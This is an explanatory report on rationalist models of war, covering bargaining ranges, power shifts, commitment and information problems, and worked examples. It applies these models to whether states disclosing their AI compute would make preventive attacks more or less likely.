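# Transparency, Shifting Power and Preventive War, and What They Imply for Disclosing AI Compute

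## Bargaining, power shifts and what states can know about each other

A preventive war is an attack, from a limited strike to a full war, that a state launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The political scientist Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, counts the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as one because its aim was to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons, though he turned out to have no nuclear weapons programme. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether a state makes itself safer by showing its rivals what it is building, or that it is building nothing. In some of their models it does, while in others openness makes no difference or even gives the rival a reason to attack.

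Most of these models build on the same simple account of how two states bargain when either can break off talks and fight.

### The bargaining range

Wars kill people and consume money, and governments know this before they start one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard modern statement of the puzzle this creates. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two governments from reaching such a settlement, as well as why each expected to gain something from fighting.

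Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and a prize worth 1 in total, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B respectively. Fighting is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Suppose a peaceful split would give A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers the split to war if x is more than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which means x is less than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the war.

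Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, each gets 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting. In this example, A's greater strength gets it a better deal but does not cause a war.

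In this model, c measures the costs of fighting relative to the value of the prize, so a government that cares little about the territory has a high c even if it expects few casualties. When the stakes are very high, c is low and the range is narrow, though it does not disappear as long as fighting costs something.

The result needs three assumptions, and Fearon thinks none of them is especially strong. There has to be one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value. And the prize has to be divisible. This last assumption looks the weakest, since two princes cannot each have half a throne. Fearon answers that states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the deal (the United States bought Alaska from Russia), and that they could in principle even draw lots. Powell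 (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements both sides prefer to fighting, but the states have no way to hold each other to them.

### Power shifts and two kinds of attack

A power shift is a change in what each side could expect to gain from fighting. Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% over the next few years, which moves the bargaining range for A's share of the prize from 0.5–0.7 to 0.8–1. B could get between 0.3 and 0.5 of the prize in a peaceful deal today, but at most 0.2 after the shift. The prospect of this loss is B's motive for preventive war. As Fearon points out, B can have this motive even if it doesn't expect A to invade, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

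The source of a power shift matters a great deal for transparency. An exogenous power shift comes from something other than a decision to arm, such as economic growth. Kocher's example is the rise of the Japanese and German economies relative to the American one in the 1980s, which he notes Washington never treated as a security threat. An endogenous power shift is one that a state brings about by choosing to invest in military capability, as Iran would if it built nuclear weapons. Iran's economy was, if anything, in relative decline when Kocher wrote, yet he expected a bomb to make the country safe from American invasion for the first time.

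In *Known Unknowns*, the article Kocher was discussing, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid power shifts are endogenous. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, adds that economic growth alone rarely produces a shift of that size. Powell uses "endogenous" differently, for a concession that strengthens the state receiving it and so lets it demand more. The standard example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. In this report, the word always refers to a decision to arm.

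A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike first. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers with no sheriff to stop them. Both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but each would do best by shooting the other in the back. If one sees the other reach for his holster, he has a reason to draw.

Powell argues that the same mechanism lies behind preventive war and pre-emptive attack. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that this is because a state that waits lets the first-strike advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and very fast shift in power. The terms are still worth keeping apart because the two decisions require different information. A state considering preventive war has to judge how strong its rival will be in some years, while a state considering a pre-emptive attack has to judge whether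 its rival is about to strike. Writers on AI do not always observe this distinction. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence and calls the danger "pre-emptive war", although an attack meant to stop a rival from developing it is preventive in the sense used here.

### Promises and secrets

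If a bargain that both sides prefer always exists, something must get in its way. Fearon's two explanations are commitment problems and information problems.

A commitment problem arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it becomes stronger. Before the First World War, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would be free to break that promise.

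An information problem arises when a state does not know something about its rival that matters to the bargain, such as the rival's strength or whether it is arming. In 1903 the Russian government turned down a series of Japanese proposals over Korea and Manchuria, largely because it believed Japan was too weak to dare attack. Fearon's explanation combines this ignorance with states' incentive to bluff, which means a rival cannot simply ask and believe the answer.

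Scholars dispute how separate these two problems are, and the answer affects what one should expect from openness. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that most apparent commitment problems are really information problems. Every preventive war ends at some point. If it ends in a settlement that holds, the two states could have signed that settlement at the start had they foreseen it, so they lacked foresight. If no settlement can hold, the war must continue until one side is physically unable to fight, and the prospect of such a war should frighten both sides into a deal. Gartzke concludes that wars caused by commitment problems alone must be rare and very destructive.

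The argument works less well for a strike on a weapons programme. The later peace may hold because the bombs removed what the attacker feared, which a signed agreement could not have done beforehand. The rising state could dismantle the programme itself, and Fearon allows that such a state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. But its rival would then need to know that it had really done so, so information would matter again.

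Powell argues in the opposite direction, using the years before the Second World War. In most information models, better knowledge brings peace because the two sides would always strike a deal if they knew everything. In 1938 Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, it became increasingly confident that it knew them and concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy him. Powell does not deny that uncertainty shaped the 1930s, but he argues that a model in which full knowledge always prevents war cannot describe a government that chose to fight as it became more certain of its opponent's aims.

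### What a rival is and what it is doing

A state may be uncertain about two different things. The first is its rival's characteristics, including how strong it is, how much it would suffer for the prize, and what it ultimately wants. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) models these by giving each country a "type" that combines its fighting capabilities with its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the costs of war. Each country knows its own type but may be unsure of the other's.

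A state may also be uncertain about what its rival is doing, above all whether it is arming. Kocher observes that Iran consistently described its nuclear programme as peaceful, which it would also have done if it had wanted a bomb.

Showing a rival an existing army changes only what the rival believes. But transparency about new military investment can prevent the investment itself, because a government that expects its rival to see the work and bomb it may never start. This is why peace prevails in Debs and Monteiro's hidden-investment model when military investment is perfectly transparent. Transparency can't prevent growth in power in this way when no one decided on that growth, because there is no decision to deter.

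The distinction between the two weakens over time, because what a state builds in secret this year becomes part of its existing strength a few years later. Russia misjudged Japanese strength in 1903, but Fearon traces the mistake partly to a decade of reforms, training and investment in the Japanese army, whose effects the Japanese understood much better than the Russians did.

### Four kinds of disclosure

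People who call for transparency between rivals may want to know how much a state has, what it is building, where it keeps what it has, or what it intends. The example from the bargaining range shows how different the effects of these disclosures can be.

The case for openness is strongest when states disagree about how strong one of them is. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war, but B thinks it is 30%. B then values fighting at 0.6 (a 70% chance of winning, less the cost of 0.1) and will let A have no more than 0.4. A will not accept less than 0.5, so there is no deal. If A can prove its strength, any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is again acceptable to both, and they can settle.

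Disclosing what A is building can have the opposite effect. Suppose B knows exactly how strong A is now, and A then reveals a programme that will raise its chance of winning to 90%. B learns that its share will shrink, which gives it a new reason to attack now. If A had known in advance that B would find out, it might not have begun the programme. Disclosure can therefore prevent an attack or provoke one, depending largely on whether it comes before or after A decides to start the programme.

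B can learn little from location about how strong A is or will be, but can use it to choose targets. Suppose that with a good list of targets B could strike first and cut A's chance of winning from 60% to 40%. An attack is now worth 0.5 to B, so B will accept no split that gives A more than 0.5. A still will not take less than 0.5, so the bargaining range has closed. Fearon describes a similar difficulty for Japan, which could not explain to the Russians how it planned to beat them without making the plan less likely to work. But inspectors need to know where things are before they can check any of a state's other claims. Information that proves compliance with an agreement can therefore also help a rival to attack, a problem that later sections call the transparency-security trade-off.

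States have difficulty proving their intentions. A can promise to ask for no more than 0.6 however strong it becomes, but B has no particular reason to believe it. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models two states that do not know whether their interests conflict. The declining state can respond with limited containment short of war, which makes it less rewarding for a hostile riser to pretend to be friendly. Friendly behaviour then becomes believable enough to prevent a preventive war, even under a large power shift. In that model, preventive war is rational only when the two states know that their goals are incompatible. In Fearon's model, the states understand each other's motives perfectly from the start and one may still attack, so knowing a rival's intentions helps only if those intentions are tolerable.

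The models therefore conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different disclosures. A model in which openness keeps the peace may be about the size of an existing army, while one in which openness is useless may be about growth that everyone can already see, so both can be right.

### AI compute

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the data centers that house them. If advanced AI brings military or economic power, a state's compute is part of its strength. The stock grows fast, and rivals can see only part of it. A satellite can photograph a large data center but cannot show what the chips inside are working on. It is also unclear whether the growth is exogenous or endogenous, since private firms buy many of the chips for commercial reasons and a government could later put them to military use. The strategic value of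 more compute might also rise sharply near a certain level of AI capability, called a capability threshold. A common candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. In a compute declaration, a state tells others how much AI compute it has, where it is, or what it is used for, so a single declaration may make several of the four disclosures at once. Whether a declaration would make a preventive attack more or less likely depends on what disclosure does under each of the competing models, and on which model's conditions AI compute meets.

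## Models of misjudged strength, in which revealing capabilities prevents war

The simplest case for openness is that states fight when they disagree about which of them is stronger. The historian Geoffrey Blainey built a theory of war on this idea, writing in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If he is right, fighting is a destructive way to measure strength, and a state that lets its rival measure its strength beforehand removes the reason to fight. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera makes a similar claim in *Causes of War* (1999), where the first hypothesis is that false optimism about the outcome makes war more likely.

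Whether disclosure would help depends on why the two sides disagree, and Fearon gives three possible reasons. Leaders may believe their own propaganda about the courage of their soldiers. Military analysts may reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Or one side may know something the other does not. Disclosure directly removes only the third kind of disagreement. Blainey blamed much wartime optimism on "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", and a government in such a mood may well ignore an inspector's report. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis adds that leaders tend to fit new information to what they already believe. A government that expects hostility may therefore treat a newly disclosed arsenal as proof of hostility.

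In Fearon's account, private knowledge leads to war only because states also have reasons to bluff or to hide their strength. Otherwise they could share what they know.

### Gambling on a weak rival

Suppose one state, the proposer, offers its rival a share of a prize worth 1, and the rival can take the offer or fight. The rival's chance of winning a war is either 0.3 or 0.6. The rival knows which, but the proposer knows only that the two are equally likely. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, so war is worth 0.2 to a weak rival and 0.5 to a strong one.

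An offer of 0.5 satisfies either kind of rival and leaves the proposer 0.5 for certain. An offer of 0.2 satisfies only a weak rival. If the rival is weak, the proposer keeps 0.8. If it is strong, it fights, and the proposer can expect only 0.3 (a 40% chance of winning, less the cost of 0.1). The low offer therefore yields 0.55 on average, more than the 0.5 from the high offer, so the proposer makes it and accepts a 50% chance of war.

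| Proposer's choice | Payoff if rival is weak | Payoff if rival is strong | Average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe offer of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Low offer of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (war) | 0.55 | 50% |
| Offer after verified disclosure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0% |

More generally, let q be the proposer's estimate of the chance that the rival is strong, p_S and p_W the strong and weak rivals' chances of winning, and c_P and c_R the two sides' costs of war. The proposer gambles if

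(1 − q)(p_S − p_W) > q(c_P + c_R).

The left side is the extra share that the proposer hopes to keep from a weak rival, and the right side is what it expects to lose by fighting a strong one. With the numbers above, the proposer gambles whenever q is below 0.6. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would gamble only when q was below about 0.43, so at even odds it would make the safe offer.

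Verified disclosure brings peace in both cases, because the proposer can offer a weak rival 0.2 and a strong one 0.5. It also raises the proposer's average payoff from 0.55 to 0.65. The rival gains nothing from disclosing. A strong rival gets 0.5 and a weak one 0.2 either way, because the proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and so keeps everything that peace saves. If the two states split the savings evenly, a strong rival would get 0.6 and would have a reason to show its strength. A state's willingness to disclose therefore depends partly on who benefits from avoiding war.

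Fearon uses the same kind of gamble to argue against Blainey. Suppose both states know the rival would win with chance 0.5, but the proposer does not know whether a war would cost the rival 0.05 or 0.3. Fighting is then worth 0.45 or 0.2 to the rival. A safe offer leaves the proposer 0.55 and a low offer averages 0.6, so the proposer gambles again, even though the two states agree about their relative strength. An inventory of the rival's weapons would not help, because it would not show the proposer how much the rival minds the cost of fighting.

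Uncertainty about a rival's capabilities may be more dangerous than uncertainty about its tolerance for losses, and Debs cites work by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay to this effect. A rival's tolerance for losses affects only its own payoff from war, but its strength also affects the proposer's payoff, so a proposer that does not know the rival's strength cannot be sure of its own payoff from fighting.

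### Why the rival cannot simply say so

In the example, a weak rival gets 0.2 if the proposer knows it is weak and 0.5 if the proposer thinks it is strong. A weak rival will therefore claim to be strong whenever the claim might work. A strong rival will say the same thing, so the proposer learns nothing from the claim. The proposer still thinks the rival is equally likely to be weak or strong and still offers 0.2, so a strong rival ends up in a war even though it told the truth.

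Fearon proves more generally that if a rival can announce anything without penalty and the proposer does not pick its demand at random, the proposer makes the same demand whatever the rival announces. States bluff about weapons often enough to make such caution sensible. In the late 1950s, for example, Soviet boasts about missiles fed American fears of a "missile gap".

The same problem arose over resolve in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to give one even if it did not intend to fight. Three days earlier Jagow, the German secretary of state, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also had something to hide. He avoided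 asking directly what Britain would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

A state can make its claims more believable by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation on a threat. But these signals often work because they create a risk of war. An inspector's report or a clear satellite photograph can show whether a state is weak or strong without creating that risk, which is a large part of the appeal of verified disclosure.

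The rule that unbacked claims are worthless has exceptions. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, finds that such claims can change a rival's beliefs about resolve when two states bargain over two issues at once, roughly because a state that exaggerates how much it cares about one issue may lose concessions on the other. Fearon also allows that a state may guard its reputation for honesty if it expects to bargain often in similar circumstances. Neither exception would much help a state prove the size of its arsenal in a single serious dispute.

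If rivals can prove their strength without any downside, every strong rival that stands to gain from doing so will, and the proposer can conclude that a rival that offers no proof is weak. American officials reasoned in much this way about China in the autumn of 1950 and were badly wrong.

### Strength that works only in secret

American forces in Korea were then deciding whether to advance into the North. China had warned them not to, but it had not visibly mobilised or prepared Beijing for air raids. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) recounts that in late November American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had in fact moved over 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They hid by day, under orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. General MacArthur launched his offensive on 24 November, and the Chinese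 counterattack defeated it.

If China had shown these troops, it might have deterred the advance. But American aircraft might then have destroyed them before they could fight, and Washington might have sent a larger force. A state in this position wants its opponent to think it is strong during bargaining but weak if they end up fighting.

In Slantchev's model, the state with the secret makes a demand. Its opponent can accept, or it can refuse and then choose whether to pay for extra arms before the war. The secretive state wins with chance s if it is strong and w if it is weak. If the opponent arms, these chances fall to s′ and w′. The model assumes that the extra arms cost k, where

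w − w′ < k < s − s′,

so that arming is worthwhile only against a strong state.

For example, suppose the opponent can arm at a cost of 0.1, which cuts a strong state's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 and a weak state's from 0.3 to 0.25. War costs each side another 0.1. The opponent initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and it will arm if it puts the chance of facing a strong state above one third. A strong state can reveal its strength by demanding 0.7, but the opponent then refuses about 56% of the time and fights fully armed. It can instead make a weak state's demand of about 0.53, which the opponent accepts. Both choices are worth about 0.53 to the strong state, and in equilibrium it feigns weakness half the time.

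With these numbers the deception carries no risk of war. In other cases the modest demand would yield so little that the strong state would rather fight even an armed opponent. It will then feign weakness only if the opponent might refuse and go to war unprepared. Slantchev finds that a larger advantage from surprise can lead to less deception, because an opponent with more to lose from being caught unprepared will arm as a precaution.

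Some capabilities make the problem worse because they stop working once the other side understands them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast these with a new tank, which still works after the enemy has heard of it. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear of countermeasures. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode, Long explains that the Soviet navy responded with longer-range missiles, which let it keep its submarines closer to home, protected by its own forces.

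By the 1980s American admirals were discussing their anti-submarine capabilities openly in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines even if it knew it needed them. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, generalise from such cases. States are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they have, or could develop, another way of doing the same job, and if they doubt that the rival can counter it. This makes it hard to correct misjudgments through disclosure, because states will guard most closely the unique capabilities that a rival could easily neutralise, and those may be very important in a war.

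A partial disclosure can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false information about how they worked. But a state can also use partial disclosure to mislead, since even a true disclosure may give a rival a false picture if the state chooses what to leave out. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing a capability so that competitors waste money defending against something they only half understand.

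States may also hide weakness. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. A larger power that cannot rule the weapons out may hesitate to attack, so ambiguity gives the small power some of the protection of an arsenal without the expense. Similarly, in the first example, if the proposer had thought it 70% likely that the rival was strong, it would have offered every rival 0.5 and there would have been no war. Inspections would then have left a weak rival 0.3 worse off without making peace more secure, and would have given it a reason to arm. But ambiguity may also lead the larger power to attack because it cannot rule the weapons out, when an inspection might have prevented the attack.

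### Mutual optimism between rational states

Blainey's theory also faces a more basic objection. A rational government that sees its opponent is willing to fight should suspect that the opponent knows something encouraging, and become less confident itself. The opponent should reason the same way. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly hold different estimates of the same event. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) applies a related argument to states and concludes that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational opponents if either can choose a peaceful settlement.

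Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar answered them in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). They argue that the result depends on letting either side bring about a settlement on its own. In ordinary crisis bargaining, a state can make an offer, but its opponent may refuse and fight. They find that mutual optimism can lead rational states to war under these rules.

The proposer and its strong rival fit their side of the dispute fairly well. Before making its offer, the proposer thinks it has a 55% chance of winning, while the strong rival knows its own chance is 60%. These estimates add up to 115%, so the two are mutually optimistic. But after each subtracts its cost of war, together they expect only 0.95 from fighting over a prize worth 1, so even on their own estimates there is a deal both would prefer to war. The proposer passes it up because it hopes its rival is weak and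 will accept less.

When the rival refuses 0.2, the proposer learns that the rival is strong and would willingly offer more. But if the rules allowed a second offer, weak rivals would also refuse the first, and a refusal would no longer show that the rival is strong. More time to talk therefore does not solve the problem if states can still gain from bluffing.

Debs shows how optimism can survive when states are uncertain about more than one thing. In his two-period model, a strong state makes a harsh offer in the hope that its opponent will collapse in the first battle. The weak state refuses, hoping to survive that battle and find that the strong state lacks the will to go on. Debs illustrates this with the Pacific War of 1941–1945. Disclosing forces could correct the strong state's hope of a quick collapse, but it would do much less to change the weak state's hope, which depends on how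 long its opponent is willing to fight.

### Transparency in real disputes

In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord found that transparency often made crises worse. By transparency they mean mainly the openness of a country's politics, including its press and public debates. An open society produces a lot of contradictory information, and foreign leaders can pick out whatever confirms their fears. Journalists may also give more attention to belligerent statements than to conciliatory ones, and publicity can make quiet compromise harder. These findings are good evidence against the idea that more information is always better. They are less relevant to Fearon's private-information problem, because a noisy public debate about policy is different from a verified count of weapons.

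Dan Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007) studies how international bodies deliberately provide information, with cases from the Concert of Europe to United Nations peacekeeping. Lindley finds that monitors in buffer zones had surprising difficulty making the two sides more transparent to each other. United Nations missions had more success when they helped run political transitions, as in Namibia and Cambodia, where they could refute dangerous rumours. An outside source seems to help most when people lack good information of their own and are willing to believe it, and rival great powers may not be willing.

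The theory is hard to test statistically because states at peace are uncertain about each other too. Gartzke illustrates this with poker. Players bet against each other because they cannot see each other's cards, but they also cannot see them in hands where someone folds early. In the first example, the proposer has the same information and makes the same low offer each time, yet only half the disputes end in war. Peace is therefore weak evidence that two states understood each other well.

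Some kinds of uncertainty may make states more cautious. Fearon points out that if military technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes less attractive to governments that care most about survival. Uncertainty may also have made Ukraine more cautious before the Russian invasion of February 2022. Its government did not know whether to expect a coup attempt, a limited offensive in the east or a full invasion, or how much help the West would send. It held back from general mobilisation, which would have hurt the economy and might have given Russia a pretext to invade. Better information about Russia's plans might have led Kyiv to mobilise earlier, but it is unclear whether this would have prevented the war.

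## Models of visible power shifts, in which information does not prevent war

In the models of misjudged strength, a state can prevent a war by proving how strong it is, because this corrects its rival's mistake. But a commitment problem can lead two states to fight even if they agree exactly about their present and future strength. Fearon showed this in 1995 with a model in which neither state has any secrets. The declining state attacks only because it knows that its rival will grow stronger and demand more, so agreement about relative strength, which Blainey expected to bring peace, is part of the reason for war.

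Fearon illustrates such demands with the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have considerable leverage over American policy, though it would not have invaded the United States.

### How the bargain fails

In a simplified version of the model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly income from a territory. Both value a payoff next period at d times the same payoff today, where d is the discount factor. A prize of 1 in every period is therefore worth 1/(1 − d) in total, or 10 if d is 0.9.

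The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and a war in any later period with probability p + S, where S is the size of the shift. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good, and the war costs the declining state c_D and the rising state c_R in every period from then on. In each period of peace, the declining state proposes a split, and the rising state accepts it or fights.

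If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p − c_D)/(1 − d).

If it waits, it can have at most the whole prize in the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period the rising state could get p + S − c_R per period by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. This leaves the declining state 1 − p − S + c_R per period, and waiting is worth at most

1 + d(1 − p − S + c_R)/(1 − d).

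War is unavoidable if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d and cancelling terms gives

dS > (1 − d)p + c_D + d·c_R.

The left side is the shift, discounted because it arrives one period later. The right side is mostly the costs that the two states avoid by staying at peace. The small term (1 − d)p appears because the rising state can give up its whole share for one period, before it becomes strong.

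Suppose d is 0.9, p is 0.3 and both costs are 0.1. The right side is then 0.22, so any shift larger than about 0.24 leads to war.

| Shift | Declining state's share after the shift | Value of waiting | Value of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 6 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 6 | War |

The war in the second row is wasteful because it gives the declining state 6 and the rising state 2, out of a possible 10. A permanent split of 0.7 and 0.3 would give them 7 and 3, so both would prefer it to war. But after the shift the rising state could get 0.7 per period by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.3.

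Higher costs of war make peace easier to keep. If both costs were 0.2, war would require a shift of about 0.46. Patience makes peace harder to keep, although it helps in many models of cooperation. If d were only 0.5, war would require a shift of more than 0.6, because the declining state would care less about its poor share later.

Most attacks are less decisive than the model assumes. A strike on a weapons programme may only delay it, in which case the attacker gains less than in the model and may have to strike again.

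### Comparison with the published conditions

Neither Fearon nor Powell published the inequality in exactly this form, but it follows directly from a more general condition in Powell's article. Let M_R and M_D be what the rising and declining states can secure by fighting, and let B be the value of all present and future prizes. Bargaining breaks down if

d·M_R(next period) − M_R(now) > B − [M_R(now) + M_D(now)].

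The left side measures how fast the rising state's position improves. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states together save by not fighting. Substituting the per-period costs gives the inequality above. In the example, the surplus is 2. The left side is 4.3 for the shift of 0.5 and 1.6 for the shift of 0.2, so only the larger shift brings war.

Powell applies this condition to preventive war, assuming that fighting destroys a fraction f of the prize. If the states are very patient, war follows when S(1 − f) > f. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift must therefore exceed 0.25 for war to follow, which is close to the result above.

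Fearon's own condition is much easier to meet, because in his model the rising state makes the demands. It takes everything that peace saves and leaves the declining state only what it could get by fighting. Fearon treats the cost of war as a single payment, C, and finds that the declining state attacks if

d(p + S) − p > C(1 − d)².

A cost of 0.1 in every period is equivalent to a one-time cost of 1 when d is 0.9. With the other numbers unchanged, a shift of only about 0.04 is then enough to cause war, so even the shift of 0.2 would cause one. The shifts that satisfy the worked inequality are therefore so large that the declining state attacks even when the rules of bargaining favour it.

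Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept the rising state's new demands, its bargaining position would not worsen, and it would have no need to attack now.

### Slow shifts and expensive peace

A shift of 0.24 in one period is large. An economy usually takes decades to rise, which gives the two states many opportunities to adjust their bargain. The statistical studies discussed later address how often faster shifts occur.

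But Krainin (2015) finds that even relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and connects this result to power transition theory, an older school that explains major wars by long-term changes in relative power. Suppose that in the example the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.8 in five steps of 0.1. No single step is large enough to cause war. But even if the declining state kept the whole prize for all five periods before the shift was complete, and 0.3 of it afterwards, it would get only 5.87. It can get 6 by fighting at the start, so it attacks. If the same rise took ten steps of 0.05, waiting would be worth about 7.3 and there would be no war.

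Powell also describes how war can occur without a power shift. Most bargaining models include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of arming. A state may have to spend heavily every year to deter its rival, and it may prefer to fight once and then stop spending. If both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war when it would destroy a smaller fraction of their resources than they jointly spend on deterrence.

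President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He apparently believed deterrence would work but doubted the country could bear the cost forever. Disclosure would help only if it let both sides manage with smaller forces.

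### Disclosing a shift that is certain to come

If both states already know the size of the shift and the costs of war, an inspector's report gives them no new information, and the declining state would still attack even if it could verify every figure.

The declining state may still be unsure when the shift will happen. Krainin finds that a power shift may cause war only after some delay. Suppose that, in the example, the rising state's chance of winning will stay at 0.3 for one more period and then jump to 0.8. The declining state does best to bargain for one period and attack in the next, which is worth 6.2 to it, while attacking at once is worth 6. A schedule of when new forces will enter service would therefore help it choose when to attack. Without the schedule, it might attack too early or wait too long.

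Governments do seem to reason this way. *Putin's Preventive War*, an article on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, counts Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as a preventive war. Israel wanted to act before Egypt could absorb a huge new supply of arms, which President Nasser had publicly announced the year before.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the risk of war before one state develops artificial superintelligence comes more from commitment problems than from private information. If that is right, rivals could understand each other's AI programmes well and still have a reason to fight.

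### Disclosing a shift that the rival only suspects

Real governments rarely know how fast a rival will rise. In *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017), states estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than in models that assume states know the shift in advance.

In the worked example, suppose the declining state thinks there is a 40% chance that the shift of 0.5 will come next period and a 60% chance that it never will. Waiting is then worth 6.4 on average, more than the 6 it would get from war, so it waits. It would attack only if it put the chance of the shift above about 49%. If the rising state truthfully discloses whether the shift is coming, the declining state attacks when the answer is yes, so disclosure raises the chance of war from zero to 40%.

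Disclosure can also prevent war. A declining state that initially thinks a power shift is 60% likely will attack if it learns nothing more, but proof that no shift is coming would stop it. Disclosure is therefore most dangerous when a rival underestimates a real shift, and most useful when a rival fears one that will not happen.

Bas and Schub report that data on power shifts and interstate wars support their model. The Vanderbilt dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* reaches a similar result with a measure of how uncertain states were about coming shifts. Large expected shifts made war more likely, but less so when states were more uncertain. These findings fit the example but are not conclusive, because shifts that are hard to foresee may differ in other ways from predictable ones.

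The dissertation also models a rising state that deliberately stalls negotiations. Talks often drag on for innocent reasons, so the declining state cannot always tell when a delay is deliberate. It may therefore tolerate a delay that lets the rising state finish its rise in peace. If the declining state knew the delay was deliberate, it might attack while it still had the advantage.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

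So far, neither state has been able to change the size of the shift. But the rising state in the example has a strong reason to reduce it. A shift of 0.5 leads to a war that is worth 2 to the rising state. If it could limit the shift to 0.24, the declining state would not attack, and the rising state would get almost 4.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) makes this a general objection to the commitment problem. In his model, power shifts never lead to war if states can negotiate over what makes them powerful. States sometimes do this when they create demilitarised zones or abandon armament programmes. Fearon had earlier noted a similar practice in classical European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains.

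If Chadefaux is right, anyone explaining a preventive war has to show why such negotiations failed or required too great a sacrifice. He names three obstacles. First, a state that gives up weapons to reassure one rival may become vulnerable to another. Second, domestic politics can get in the way, for instance if an army or an industry depends on the programme. Third, resources can be fungible, meaning that a state can easily turn them from one use to another, so it may find it hard to give up military potential without also giving up something it needs for civilian purposes.

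A concession can itself shift power, so it might lead to endless further demands. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that bargain over territory, where each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it holds. He finds that they never fight if small transfers of territory cause only small changes in the odds. The state making the demands takes territory in steps, each small enough that its rival would rather give it up than fight.

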